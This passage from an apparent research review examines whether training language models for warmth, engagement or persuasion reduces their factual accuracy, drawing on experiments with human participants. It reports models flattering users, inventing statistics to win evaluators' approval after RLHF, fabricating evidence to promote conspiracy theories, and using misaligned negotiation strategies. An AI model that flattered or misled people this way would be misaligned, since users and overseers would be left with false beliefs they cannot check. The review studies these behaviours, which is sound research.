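The researchers asked the original and warm models questions about general knowledge, common misconceptions, disinformation and medicine, and used GPT-4o to mark the answers. The original models got 4% to 35% of questions wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on misconceptions, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on general knowledge. After adjusting for the model and the task, the average increase was 7.43 points.

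That average is lower than the figures most readers will have seen. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, and in a university announcement Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner (2026) describe the warm models as "up to 30% less accurate". Average increases exceeded 10 points only when the researchers made the questions harder to answer honestly. The increase was 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, 11 when the user stated a wrong answer ("I think the answer is London"), and 12.1 when the message contained both a wrong answer and an emotion. It was only 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model or deferred to it.

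Warm models also gave shorter answers, but adjusting for length reduced the effect only slightly, to 6.99 points. On standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, four of the five models did about as well as before, but the smallest, Llama-8b, lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. A developer who ran only these tests would probably have missed the problem.

### Warmth or fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on text of any style can damage a model. To test for this, Ibrahim and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the same conversations in a cold style, direct and emotionally neutral, and fine-tuned three of the larger models on the result. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. For those three models, the loss of accuracy seems to come from the warm style rather than from fine-tuning in general.

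Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They took a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same public collection and trained two copies each of three models (Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and a version of DeepSeek-R1), one on warm rewrites and the other on the original replies. Averaged across the three models, the scores on the warmth study's four types of question were as follows.

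| Test | Before training | Original replies | Warm replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions | 76.3% | 69.3% | 70.7% |
| General knowledge | 56.3% | 49.3% | 49.7% |
| Medicine | 64.3% | 59.3% | 59.0% |
| Honesty under pressure | 49.7% | 46.3% | 54.7% |

On the first three tests, the models lost about six points whether or not the replies were warm. Shi and colleagues attribute this loss to the mismatch between training on long conversations and testing mostly on single questions.

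The two studies may both be right about the models they tested. Small models seem to lose knowledge more easily in fine-tuning, and Shi and colleagues trained two models with about 8 billion weights on nearly ten times as many conversations as the cold comparison, which used models with at least 32 billion. The tests also differed. Shi and colleagues tested medicine and misconceptions with multiple-choice questions, which leave a model no room to soften a correction. Their sycophancy test could hardly have detected an increase, because all three models gave the sycophantic answer more than 93% of the time before the experiment.

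Some of Shi and colleagues' other results suggest that warmth does matter. When they merely instructed GPT-4o-mini to be warm, its general-knowledge score fell from 73.2% to 62.0%. Lost knowledge can't explain that fall, because an instruction leaves the weights unchanged. They also trained the three models on 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely. Warm versions of these examples barely changed misconception scores but reduced honesty under pressure by 23, 9 and 13 points. When the tone varied with the task (for example, firm for false beliefs and warm for emotional support), honesty fell by 8 and 6 points in two models and rose by 20 in the third.

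Warmth can therefore reduce accuracy, but it is uncertain how much of the 7.43 points it explains, especially for the smaller models. The loss also looks avoidable. Among the prompts that Shi and colleagues tried, GPT-4o-mini scored highest on general knowledge when told to be warm about feelings and direct about facts.

### Agreement, trust and judgement

The warmth experiments had no users, so they cannot show whether people would reward the less accurate model. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured what 2,405 Americans thought of themselves and of the AI after replies that either endorsed or disapproved of what a person had done in a conflict. They did not train a model.

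In two of the three experiments, 1,605 participants imagined themselves in a dilemma posted to a Reddit forum, where members had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Each read one reply. In the other experiment, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model for eight turns. The agreeing model in these chats endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial systems do.

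The table shows how much higher or lower participants' ratings were, on seven-point scales, when the AI agreed with them.

| Rating | Imagined dilemma, tone varied | Imagined dilemma, source varied | Live chat about a real conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I was in the right" | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
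| Would come back with similar questions | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People the AI agreed with were more sure of themselves and less willing to apologise. They also rated the AI more highly and trusted it about 6–9% more. The effects went in the same direction in all three experiments but were smaller in the live chats. There, the effect on willingness to make amends was about a third to a half as large as in the imagined dilemmas, perhaps because people had already made up their minds about conflicts from their own lives.

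These results are about judgement, and only some of them bear on accuracy. In the imagined dilemmas, the forum had judged the person to be in the wrong, so participants who felt more in the right had moved away from the majority view. The real conflicts had no such verdict. Some of those 800 people had presumably behaved well, and the agreeing model may have given them the more accurate reply.

The comparison also had no neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. Without one, it is unclear how much of the difference came from agreement making people surer and how much from disapproval making them doubt themselves. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, did use a neutral model. In a single-conversation study with 1,099 participants, the agreeing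 model did not lead people to blame the other party more, or to consider that person's perspective less, than the neutral one did. Blaming someone else is a different measure from feeling in the right, but the result suggests that disapproval accounts for part of the effect Cheng and colleagues found.

People still preferred agreement in a fairer comparison. In another of the studies by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 500 people had short conversations with an agreeing, a neutral and a challenging model, without labels and in random order. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 54.6% chose the agreeing model, compared with the 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was the easiest to talk to. The minority who preferred the challenging model were more likely to say that it gave the most objective advice.

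Cheng and colleagues also varied the tone of the replies, which helps connect their results to the warmth experiments. Participants were not significantly more willing to return after a warm, human-like reply than after a neutral, machine-like one, and they did not rate its quality higher. Agreement increased both willingness to return and quality ratings. A company that trained a model only on whether users say they will come back might therefore make it more agreeable but not warmer. In that case, the accuracy lost through warmth would be a poor estimate of the accuracy lost through training for engagement.

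Cheng and colleagues write that sycophancy "drives engagement", but they measured people's stated intention to use the model again, right after one reply or one chat. People may say they would return and then forget about it. The choice among three models is a little closer to real use, but people also made it after a few minutes of conversation.

### Approval without correctness

Developers train assistants on human ratings, usually through a reward model. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how this affects the people who rate the answers. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-2-7B to answer questions about long stories and argue for each answer. In one version, the reward model was trained on users' choices from Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose the better of two models' replies.

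Afterwards, 35 evaluators had three minutes per question to decide whether the model was right. They could consult the story, and they earned more for correct verdicts. The share of answers they accepted rose by 9.4 percentage points after training, although the model was hardly more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share they accepted rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. In a similar experiment with computer programs, acceptance rose by 14.3 points, again with little improvement in correctness.

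After training, the model was better at defending wrong answers. It had invented evidence before training too, but evaluators had sometimes found that evidence irrelevant or nonsensical. The evidence it invented after training was more convincing. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it, but the model had made up the statistics.

Approval in this study means that an evaluator believed an answer was correct. People can believe an answer without enjoying it, and the reverse, so this measure is further from engagement than a thumbs-up is. But it directly tests the audience effect, since everyone who accepted a wrong answer came away with a false belief.

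Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found faults in the experiment's code that made honest answers almost impossible to learn. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), but the code cut them to about 480 before passing them to the model. According to a check with GPT-4o, this made 86–88% of the questions unanswerable. The reward model received none of the story. With no way to find the right answer and no penalty for a wrong one, the model learned mainly to sound convincing and nearly always gave the same letter as its answer.

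Chandna and colleagues then repeated the Chatbot Arena version with the full stories, a newer model and an instruction to reason before answering. This time, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from access to the full story. They repeated only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation. In the programming experiment, they found that the code had cut short about a third of the problems, a less severe version of the same fault.

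The faults in training do not change the finding that evaluators in the original study accepted more wrong answers. But the result now describes training against a judge who cannot check the answer, and no longer describes competent training on careful ratings. Paid annotators with a source document can check the answer if they have enough time. A user who asks about an unfamiliar illness often can't, and that user is the one who presses the thumbs-up button. Chandna and colleagues draw a similar distinction between annotators' feedback and users' feedback, and accept that optimising for users' feedback has already misled people in products. OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 is probably the best-known case.

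The repeated experiment also shows that training on human preferences can improve accuracy. Once the reward model could compare an answer with the story, the model trained with it answered correctly far more often, even though the reward model was trained only on users' choices between chatbots.

### Whether users reward accuracy over time

Every approval measure so far was taken within minutes of the reply, too soon to reflect mistakes that users discover later. If those mistakes drive people away, the trade-off would apply only to short-term ratings and would disappear when developers trained models on long-term use.

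No published experiment lasting days or weeks appears to have measured both how much people chose to use a chatbot and how accurate it was, so the relationship between the two over such periods remains untested.

The closest experiment is a three-week trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, which randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to an agreeing, neutral or challenging model, or to no AI. Those with a model discussed a personal topic, such as a relationship or a career decision, every other day. Participants consistently found the agreeing model more helpful and understanding than the neutral one, and said they were more likely to act on its advice. Their sense of being understood grew over the three weeks, even though the model kept no memory of earlier conversations.

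By the end, people with the agreeing model were nearly as inclined to seek advice from it as from close friends and family, a gap 0.37 points smaller than the neutral group's on a seven-point scale. They were also slightly less satisfied with their real social interactions (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent no less time with other people. The agreeing model did not make them significantly more certain of their views or less intellectually humble than the neutral one did. This fits poorly with the idea that agreement steadily distorts people's judgement.

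Nobody in the trial seems to have tired of being agreed with, which is weak evidence against the hope that users learn to prefer accuracy. However, the researchers set the schedule, so the number of conversations doesn't show who would have come back unprompted. Users would also rarely discover within three weeks that advice about a career or a marriage was wrong. They are more likely to catch mistakes about train times or tax forms, which the trial did not cover.

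Other long trials leave the same gap. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a six-week study of a chatbot that coached people to be more active. Participants trusted the empathetic version more, and their step counts tended to improve more with it. The weekly questionnaires asked about trust, engagement and ease of use, but not whether the coaching was correct. Eighteen participants did not complete the study. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarises Fang and colleagues' four-week randomised study of chatbot use. Which version people received had no significant effect. Those who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more emotionally dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

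Whether long-term use would reward accuracy depends largely on how often people notice mistakes. Suppose a more agreeable model makes 7.4 extra errors per 100 answers, as in the warmth experiments. Suppose also, with invented figures, that users notice one error in 10 and that half of the errors they notice make someone leave. The extra errors would then drive away 0.37 users per 100 answers, and the developer would still gain users overall if agreeableness kept one additional user for every 250 answers. If users noticed half the errors, agreeableness would have to keep one additional user for every 54 answers. The same measure of engagement could therefore favour accuracy in a travel assistant, where users may notice more of the mistakes, and agreement in a companion app.

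### How much of the chain has human evidence

The evidence from real people is strongest for the claim that a model's agreement increases approval. People rated agreeing models higher, chose them over other models more often and were more likely to say they would return. This held whether the alternative was neutral or disapproving, and the effect lasted for three weeks. In those studies, people mostly approved of support for their own side of a personal matter, and such support is often neither true nor false.

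Evidence that optimising for approval leads people to accept false answers comes mainly from Wen and colleagues, whose reward model had no access to the facts. The warmth experiments show that a pleasant style can bring more factual errors, but no users judged the answers. Only experiments with simulated users have shown that a model rewarded for approval learns to make false statements that earn it, as when Williams and colleagues' assistant learned to claim that it had booked a ticket. The missing experiment would train a model on whether real people come back, then check whether its answers had become less accurate.

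## Whether the trade-off holds across model generations and providers

Most of the evidence from human participants comes from models released in 2024 and 2025, many of them OpenAI's. If optimising language models for persuasion generally makes them less accurate, the loss should also appear in newer models and in other companies' models. If the loss came instead from how OpenAI trained a few versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the finding may already be out of date.

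A newer model can improve in three ways. It may make fewer false claims whatever its instructions, it may refuse to argue for something false, or it may lose less accuracy when someone optimises it to persuade. Only the last changes the trade-off. For example, if accuracy rises from 78% to 90% under ordinary instructions and from 62% to 74% under persuasive ones, the newer model is 12 points more accurate in both cases but still loses 16 points when instructed to persuade.

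### Old and new models in the British experiments

In the British experiments, which ran from December 2024 to May 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues found large differences in accuracy between models. In the second of their three studies, the fact-checker rated more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims inaccurate, about the same share as for a version of Llama-3.1-8B, a far smaller model. The share was about 13 percentage points lower for GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released more than two years before GPT-4.5.

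GPT-3.5 may have done better because it made vaguer claims. A claim that trains pollute less than cars is more likely to be right than one that also gives a percentage and a year. GPT-4.5's accuracy also varied between studies. It was 56% in the second study and 72% in the third under the facts-and-evidence prompt, and 70% and 82% under other prompts. GPT-3.5 was tested only in the second study, so it is unclear whether it would have kept its lead in the third.

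The comparison between two versions of GPT-4o avoids this problem because the third study tested both. The March 2025 version was 3.50 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, and the share of its claims rated accurate was 12.53 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues believe the two versions were the same size and differed only in post-training, the training a developer gives a model after it has learned from a large body of text.

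Comparing two versions of GPT-4o can't show why the newer one was more persuasive and less accurate, and OpenAI did not disclose what it changed. OpenAI may have set out to make the model more persuasive even though this made it less accurate. But it may instead have trained the newer version to give more detailed answers because users liked them, and the extra claims could have made the model both more persuasive and less accurate. Or it may have rewarded confident answers, or made several unrelated changes, one of which affected persuasion and another accuracy.

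Persuasiveness and accuracy did not always move in opposite directions when the researchers controlled the training themselves. When they gave open models of different sizes the same training in general conversation, the larger models were more accurate and more persuasive, with persuasion rising 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in scale. Fine-tuning two Llama models on about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations raised their accuracy by 4.89 points and had no detectable effect on persuasion. The Llama models became more persuasive and less accurate only when a reward model chose their replies.

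The strongest evidence for a trade-off in commercial models therefore comes from comparing prompts within the same model. The facts-and-evidence prompt lowered accuracy by 16 points in the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and by 14 and 10 points in the two studies of GPT-4.5, but by less in the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. The size of the drop varied considerably even among models from one company, tested within six months.

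### Accuracy in newer models

*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) provides the clearest sign of improvement. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each discussed one of 60 policy issues with GPT-5.6 Terra, one of OpenAI's newer models. The experiment tested whether warning labels reduce persuasion, but it reused the exact facts-and-evidence prompt and the fact-checking procedure from the British experiments. The fact-checker rated 95.7% of the model's 12,681 claims accurate, compared with 62% for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o under the same prompt.

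The model still raised support for the policy by 12.6 points among participants who saw no label. More than half of the claims that counted as inaccurate (284 of 545) scored exactly 50 out of 100, just short of the cut-off for accuracy.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest that newer models may be able to provide more information without losing as much accuracy. They point out that GPT-5.6 Terra made 2.01 checkable claims per message, about 2.9 times the average of 0.70 in the British experiments. But that average covers all the prompts and models, including many that made few claims. Under the facts-and-evidence prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation. GPT-5.6 Terra made about 8.5, partly because its conversations were shorter.

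If models become less accurate because they run out of good evidence, GPT-5.6 Terra had an easier task. Letting it make 25 claims per conversation would allow a fairer comparison. Conversation length may not matter much, though, since the models in Lin and colleagues' American election experiment became more accurate as conversations went on.

The choice of issues could also explain some of the improvement in accuracy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr selected 60 issues on which the earlier models had been relatively persuasive, and those models may also have been more accurate on them. However, GPT-5.6 Terra's accuracy was at least 83.5% on each of the 60. Selection could explain the whole improvement only if GPT-4o had been far more accurate on these issues than on the rest, which could be checked in the original data.

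The fact-checks also took place more than a year apart, so the later ones could draw on newer web pages. GPT-5.6 Terra is likely more accurate than the March 2025 version of GPT-4o when told to persuade with facts, but the 34-point difference probably overstates how much more accurate it is.

Results for other companies' models are less encouraging. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared human persuaders, including champion debaters and professional canvassers, with six models: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the three studies of political attitudes, which ran between October 2025 and May 2026, every model received the facts-and-evidence prompt. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate.

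Those studies also suggest that newer models are still more persuasive when they make as many claims as possible. Without limits on speed or length, the models made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, and the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Thirteen group averages aren't enough to establish that inaccurate claims cause persuasion, but they give no sign that participants penalised inaccurate claims.

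Participants also seemed unable to notice inaccuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate had almost no correlation (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up. Hackenburg and colleagues argue in the 2026 paper that the accuracy of a persuasive model will therefore depend less on its audience than on whoever builds and deploys it. This would help explain why models of about the same age can differ so much.

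### Refusing to mislead

A model that refuses to promote falsehoods will mislead fewer people, even if it is no more accurate when it does agree to persuade. *It's the Thought that Counts* (2025) describes the Attempt to Persuade Eval, which FAR.AI, a research organisation, uses to test for such refusals. One model is asked to persuade a simulated user who starts with little belief in a claim, and another model judges whether each message is an attempt at persuasion. The test does not measure whether the attempts succeed or whether their claims are true.

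*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* reports that the four models FAR.AI had tested by August 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Opus and two Gemini models) almost always tried to persuade users of conspiracy theories. On plainly harmful topics, even the most cautious model tried in about a quarter of cases.

*Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research* reports that after FAR.AI showed the companies its results, GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and an updated Gemini 2.5 Pro made far fewer attempts to persuade on harmful topics. The improvement lasted in GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5, which almost never attempted persuasion on plainly harmful topics, but not in Gemini 3 Pro, which complied with nearly every request, including some about mass murder.

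GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 still refused only 15–20% of requests to argue for conspiracy theories or for undermining human control of AI, up from almost none for earlier models.

Costello and colleagues found an even larger gap between companies' models when they told the models to promote a participant's conspiracy theory and allowed them to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 complied in 97% of conversations, Grok 4 in 94% and Gemini 3 Pro in 88%. GPT-5.2 complied in only 21.4%, argued against the theory in 62.5% and declined in 15.6%. Participants' belief in their theory fell by 14.0 points after they talked to GPT-5.2 under these instructions.

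Only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims in those conversations were false, compared with 22.8% for the standard version of GPT-4o in an earlier experiment with similar instructions. Most of this difference is probably because GPT-5.2 switched sides and argued against the theories, since GPT-4o also made far fewer false claims when it argued against them. The result therefore shows that GPT-5.2 was much less prone to mislead people, but not how accurate it would have been if it had argued for the theories.

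A model that refuses to promote conspiracy theories may still campaign for a political position. GPT-5.6 Terra declined to persuade in only 5 of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's 1,500 conversations. In trial runs it had objected to one position, on a flat tax, but it accepted a slightly reworded version in all 10 tests. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) reports that four models from four companies complied in every conversation when told to argue about immigration or the minimum wage.

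Newer models can also behave badly when nobody asks them to argue for a falsehood. *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* cites a July 2026 report by Andon Labs on Vending-Bench 2, a test in which a model runs a simulated vending-machine business. Claude Opus 5 used misaligned strategies to negotiate a better price with suppliers. Safeguards that recognise harmful topics may not help here, because asking for a discount is harmless in itself.

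### Whether the drop has shrunk

To measure the drop in accuracy, researchers need to test the same model with and without optimisation for persuasion or engagement. Few experiments on newer models have done this. The table shows what researchers varied for each model and what happened to accuracy.

| Model | Published | Optimisation | Effect on accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1, 8B and 405B | 2025 | Reward model chooses replies | 2.2 points lower | Hackenburg and colleagues |
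| Llama-3.1, 8B and 405B | 2025 | Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations | 4.9 points higher | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 and March 2025 versions | 2025 | Undisclosed changes by OpenAI | 12.5 points lower in the newer version | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 2025 | Facts-and-evidence prompt | From 78% to 62% accurate | Hackenburg and colleagues |
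| GPT-4.5, second study | 2025 | Facts-and-evidence prompt | From 70% to 56% accurate | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| GPT-4.5, third study | 2025 | Facts-and-evidence prompt | From 82% to 72% accurate | Hackenburg and colleagues |
| Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B | 2026 | Reinforcement learning on a simulated juror's belief | From about one to more than six fabrications per game | *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* |
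| GPT-5.2 | 2026 | Told to promote a conspiracy theory, may invent evidence | 3.6% false, mostly while arguing against the theory | Costello and colleagues |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | Same instructions | 40.7% false, change unknown | Costello and colleagues |
| Grok 4 | 2026 | Same instructions | 82.1% false, change unknown | Costello and colleagues |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2026 | Same instructions | 88.6% false, change unknown | Costello and colleagues |
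| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2026 | Facts-and-evidence prompt | 95.7% accurate, change unknown | Rauchfleisch and Jungherr |

The percentages of false and accurate claims are not mirror images, because the two fact-checking procedures used different cut-offs.

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr gave every participant the same prompt, so they could not directly measure a drop in accuracy between prompts. But GPT-5.6 Terra was 95.7% accurate, so a different prompt could have raised its accuracy by at most 4.3 points in the same conversations. For this model, in short conversations about these issues, the drop must be well below the 10 to 16 points measured for GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 in 2025.

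In relative terms, the drop in accuracy may not have shrunk. In the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the prompt raised the share of inaccurate claims from 22% to 38%, a factor of 1.7. If 2% of GPT-5.6 Terra's claims are inaccurate under other prompts, the same prompt more than doubles that share. A voter who talks to the chatbot once would hardly notice the difference, but it matters to a regulator who wants to know whether persuasion still reduces accuracy. Testing GPT-5.6 Terra with a second prompt would show whether the relative drop has shrunk.

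The limit does not apply to other companies' models. Most claims by Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro were false when the models were allowed to invent evidence, so their accuracy can drop a long way. But the instructions in that experiment were much more extreme than a request for facts, so the figures are weak evidence of what happens when an honest operator asks for a persuasive case.

#### The same prompt can have different effects

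A loss of accuracy counts as a trade-off for persuasion only if the prompt that causes it also makes the model more persuasive. In the British experiments, the facts-and-evidence prompt was the most persuasive of eight. In an experiment with American participants in August 2025, Chen and colleagues compared the same prompt with a plain instruction to persuade. Each figure in the table is the increase in the share of people who took the model's side, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

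| Model | Plain prompt | Facts-and-evidence prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.5 points | 19.2 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 16.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Grok 4 | 14.8 points | 15.6 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 17.1 points | 12.7 points |

The gains for the first three models are small enough to be chance, but the loss for GPT-4.1 probably is not. If the prompt also made GPT-4.1 less accurate, an operator who used the prompt would lose both accuracy and persuasiveness. A campaign that tested its prompts would then choose the plain prompt and might end up with a more accurate chatbot without trying to.

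The experiment covered only two issues, so it does not overturn the British result, which was based on hundreds. But it shows that a prompt that worked well on one generation of models may not be the one operators use on the next. To measure the trade-off for a new model, researchers would first have to find out what makes that model persuasive.

#### Training newer models to persuade

None of the larger commercial models in these studies has undergone the kind of training that led Qwen to fabricate evidence. Boyi Wei and colleagues tested GPT-5.4-mini and GPT-5.5 as prosecutors in their Old Bailey games but did not train them on the juror's reactions. The much smaller Qwen models reached a comparable balance between persuading the juror and avoiding forbidden strategies when trained with the combined safeguards. It is unknown how GPT-5.5 would change if it were trained on the juror's reactions.

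Outside researchers can usually only choose among the replies a commercial model generates. In the British experiments, this made commercial models only 0.63 points more persuasive on average, much less than the gain for open models. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models' replies varied less, which left the reward model with less to choose from. If newer models are even more consistent, choosing among their replies may have little effect on either persuasion or accuracy. A developer with access to the weights would not face this limit.

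### Web search

Many chatbots can now search the web, which might reduce the drop in accuracy by giving a model more facts and a way to check them. No published experiment appears to have tested this by giving the same persuasive model a search tool in only some conversations. GPT-5.6 Terra apparently reached 95.7% without a search tool.

Search would probably help most when an operator wants the model to be accurate. It would do little to stop a model from making things up when it is allowed to, since a lack of information is presumably not why Gemini 3 Pro invented much of its evidence. A model searching for support for one side may also take false claims from partisan websites.

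The effect of search on accuracy is difficult to evaluate because the persuader and the fact-checker may find the same unreliable page. The fact-checker may then rate a false claim as accurate, which would make search seem to help more than it does. To detect this, professional fact-checkers would need to review a sample of claims from conversations with and without search.

### Models without a published test

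As of early October 2026, no published study appears to have measured how a persuasive instruction affects the accuracy of GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 4 Argon or Grok 4.6. The available evidence on Claude Opus 5 concerns its negotiations with simulated suppliers. GPT-5.6 Terra is the most recent model with a published accuracy figure under a persuasion prompt, which comes from a single experiment.

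The evidence on engagement is older still, since the newest OpenAI models in the experiments on warmth and factual accuracy were GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. A warm style might reduce a newer model's accuracy less because the model knows more, or just as much because the problem lies in how it responds to a user who is sad or mistaken. The improvement in GPT-5.6 Terra's political claims doesn't show which is true, because nobody in that experiment asked the model to be warm.

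## How long attitude shifts last and how many people they reach

False claims from a chatbot distort public opinion only if enough people hear them and are still influenced when they act. Critics doubt that these conditions are met, because attitude shifts fade, a single conversation changes little, and few people outside a paid study may choose to discuss politics with a persuasive chatbot.

### How much of the shift remains

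In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again a month after they had talked to GPT-4o. The follow-up covered two rounds of conversations, and 36% of the immediate effect remained in one and 42% in the other. AFP's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) gives a figure of around half, which it attributes to David Rand, but Hackenburg and colleagues kept the lower figures in the final version of their article. About a third of the effect remained a month after the American election experiment.

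Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, followed up after five weeks. Their chatbot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower in-state tuition rate at public colleges. Hackenburg and colleagues had the longest follow-up, contacting people again 5 to 10 months after their 2026 study comparing AI with debaters and canvassers.

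| Experiment | Time since the conversation | Share of the immediate effect left |
|---|---|---|
| British experiments, GPT-4o | 1 month | 36% and 42% |
| American election experiment | 1 month | About a third |
| Tuition for immigrants, average of three questions | 5 weeks | 57% |
| Tuition for immigrants, share of people in favour | 5 weeks | About 38% |
| AI compared with expert persuaders | 5–10 months | 14% |

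The third and fourth rows come from the same conversations. The average of three questions reflects small changes in how strongly people agree, while the share in favour counts only those who support one particular policy. Since the choice of measure alone can move the result from 38% to 57%, small differences between studies are weak evidence of which chatbot's effects last longer.

In the longest follow-up, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, with a confidence interval from 0.4 to 3.3. The human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was not distinguishable from zero. If the effects kept shrinking at the first month's rate, by about 60% each month, almost nothing would remain after ten months. The studies used different models and issues, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that most of the shift disappears quickly and a small part lasts much longer.

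Attrition could distort these figures if people who stayed persuaded were more likely to return. Of the 5,198 people in the tuition experiment, 3,412 answered the second survey. Even if the missing third had lost the whole effect, about 37% of the original effect on the three-question average would remain. In the longest follow-up, 2,782 of roughly 4,000 people returned. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated the immediate and later effects from the same conversations, and people who had talked to the AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human. The researchers did not preregister this follow-up.

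It is reasonable to argue that an effect lasting for months is hard to explain by careless answers or a wish to please the researchers. But the follow-up asked only whether people still agreed with a policy, not whether they remembered or believed the chatbot's claims. Someone may keep an opinion after forgetting the false statistic that led to it, and correcting the statistic might then do little to change that opinion.

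The British follow-up also covered only the first of three studies, before the researchers began using a reward model to make the chatbots more persuasive. It therefore cannot show whether the extra persuasion from the reward model lasts as long as the rest of the effect.

How much it matters that attitude shifts fade depends on how soon people act. A voter who changes her mind the day before an election only has to stay persuaded for a day, and a customer can buy something before the conversation ends.

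### Donations, petitions and votes

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The last tested whether a conversation affected what people did immediately afterward. 2,888 people talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to a professional canvasser or, as a control, to an AI about something unrelated. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. Compared with the control, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

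The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023, or about £36.50 per donor. Giving away part of a £1 bonus is a much smaller sacrifice. The canvassers also had to type their arguments rather than paste in prepared text. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave people another £1 and asked again. Neither Claude nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on the new donations.

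The donations are evidence that AI can change what people do, but the experiment does not show whether false claims raised any of the money. The researchers ran an automated fact-check on the messages, but the article's main text gives no accuracy figure for the donation conversations. Claude also had the same instructions throughout, to explain with concrete facts what a donation achieves. Without a less persuasive version for comparison, the experiment could not test whether greater persuasiveness reduced accuracy.

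If donors are no better at spotting false claims than the participants in the same study's attitude experiments, a fundraiser's chatbot would lose little by making such claims.

The techniques that change opinions may differ from those that produce action. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, ran two experiments with 14,779 people. AI raised the share who signed a real petition by 19.7 percentage points, but the researchers found no correlation between its effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. A 5-point change in opinion therefore can't be used to predict how many more people will sign a petition or vote.

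The later paper also reports that conversations packed with information, which changed opinions most, were less effective at producing political action. A campaign that wants signatures may therefore have less reason to use the facts-and-evidence prompt, and its loss of accuracy may be smaller than the loss that prompt caused in the British experiments.

The evidence on voting covers only intentions, which, as Rand told AFP, "aren't the same as actual votes". About one in 10 participants in the Canadian and Polish election experiments, and one in 25 in the American one, said they would now vote for the candidate the AI had supported.

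### How much one conversation changes

Whether these effects are small depends on what they are compared with. Rand told Scientific American that the American result was "not a huge effect" but substantially larger than he would expect from campaign advertisements. *Chatbots can meaningfully shift political opinions, studies find* (Myers and Rosenbluth, 2025) puts it at roughly four times the effect of television advertisements from recent presidential elections.

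Chen and colleagues found no such advantage when they tested real advertisements and a chatbot in the same experiment. They assigned each of 5,267 Americans a topic (immigration, transgender rights or the minimum wage) and either a 30–60 second advertisement, a conversation with Claude 3.7 Sonnet or a placebo. The advertisements and the chatbot won over about the same share of people, though the advertisements did 0.06 points better on the five-point agreement scale.

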